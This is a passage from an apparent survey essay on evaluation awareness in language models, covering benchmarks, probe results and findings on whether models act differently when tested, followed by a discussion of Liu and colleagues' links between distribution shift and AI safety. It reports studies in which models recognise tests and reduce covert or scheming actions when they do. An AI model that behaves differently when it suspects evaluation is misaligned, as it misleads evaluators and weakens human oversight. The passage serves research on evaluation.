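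*EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as the capability to distinguish evaluation from deployment. It cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts, on which the best score among nine leading models was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. Researchers use the same kind of score for novelty detectors, and guessing gives 0.5. A score of 0.95 implies that, at some threshold, a model would flag tests at least 68 percentage points more often than ordinary use, so it could behave very differently in the two settings. However, researchers had asked the models to classify these transcripts, and a model in the middle of a task may not consider whether it is being tested.

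Training can also make the distinction between tests and ordinary use clearer inside a model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple linear classifiers could tell the two apart from the models' internal activity even before fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on example responses. The classifiers did significantly better after fine-tuning. This comparison used one collection of user conversations and one honesty test, so the classifiers may have partly recognised the datasets, as Torralba and Efros's classifier did with image collections.

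Researchers often count the responses that mention being in a test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found no sign of awareness in more than 93.9% of responses from six models, although linear classifiers worked on every model tested.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared tests with real traffic for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Signs of evaluation awareness were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common in traditional alignment tests as in production, but at most 2.6 times as common in simulated deployments. The developers of another model, Beam, found that it voiced such awareness about as often in their own tests as in deployment, except in a test of attempts to bypass its restrictions (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). They caution that the model's failure to mention a test is not evidence that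 it is unaware of being tested.

Realistic details may not be enough to keep a model from suspecting a test. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), distinguishes clues in the test environment from clues in the task itself. If nobody yet gives models a certain high-stakes task, a model that receives it could reasonably suspect it is being tested.

Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, and another in which stated awareness of being tested had a limited effect on behaviour. By contrast, *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a finding from tests for scheming that explicit reasoning about being tested could reduce covert actions, and that interventions removing this reasoning could increase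 them. Such tests may therefore understate how often models act covertly in deployment.

### The correspondences proposed by Liu and colleagues

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, try to replace informal comparisons between the two fields with precise ones. They propose two kinds of connection. In the first, a method for handling one type of shift also helps to achieve a safety goal. In the second, the definitions of a shift and a safety problem are similar enough that methods for each can be adapted to the other.

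One example pairs covariate shift, under the name individual selection bias, with data pruning, which means choosing part of a dataset so that a model trained on that part does well on the whole. In both problems, a model trains on one distribution of inputs and must do well on another, so a correction for covariate shift can also apply to pruning. If a developer keeps each case with a known probability that is never zero, weights like Zadrozny's correct the average loss. But developers often prune by scoring every case and keeping only those in a certain range, and no weighting can then represent the kinds of case that the rule always discards.

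Pruning is much less closely connected to safety. Liu and colleagues argue that smaller datasets let researchers with little computing power train and examine advanced models, a benefit they classify as "AI democracy". Such access may well improve safety, but this is a claim about who does research and doesn't follow from the definitions.

Their other main safety categories are security, fairness and trustworthiness, and they acknowledge that many safety issues fall outside their survey. They define shift in the usual way, as a difference between joint distributions, and measure its harm by a model's expected loss in the new domain. With a loss of 1 for each missed coin, the two agents in the table would get the same score. Testing and use can count as two domains under this definition, but it doesn't cover whether a model can tell them apart or has any reason to behave differently.
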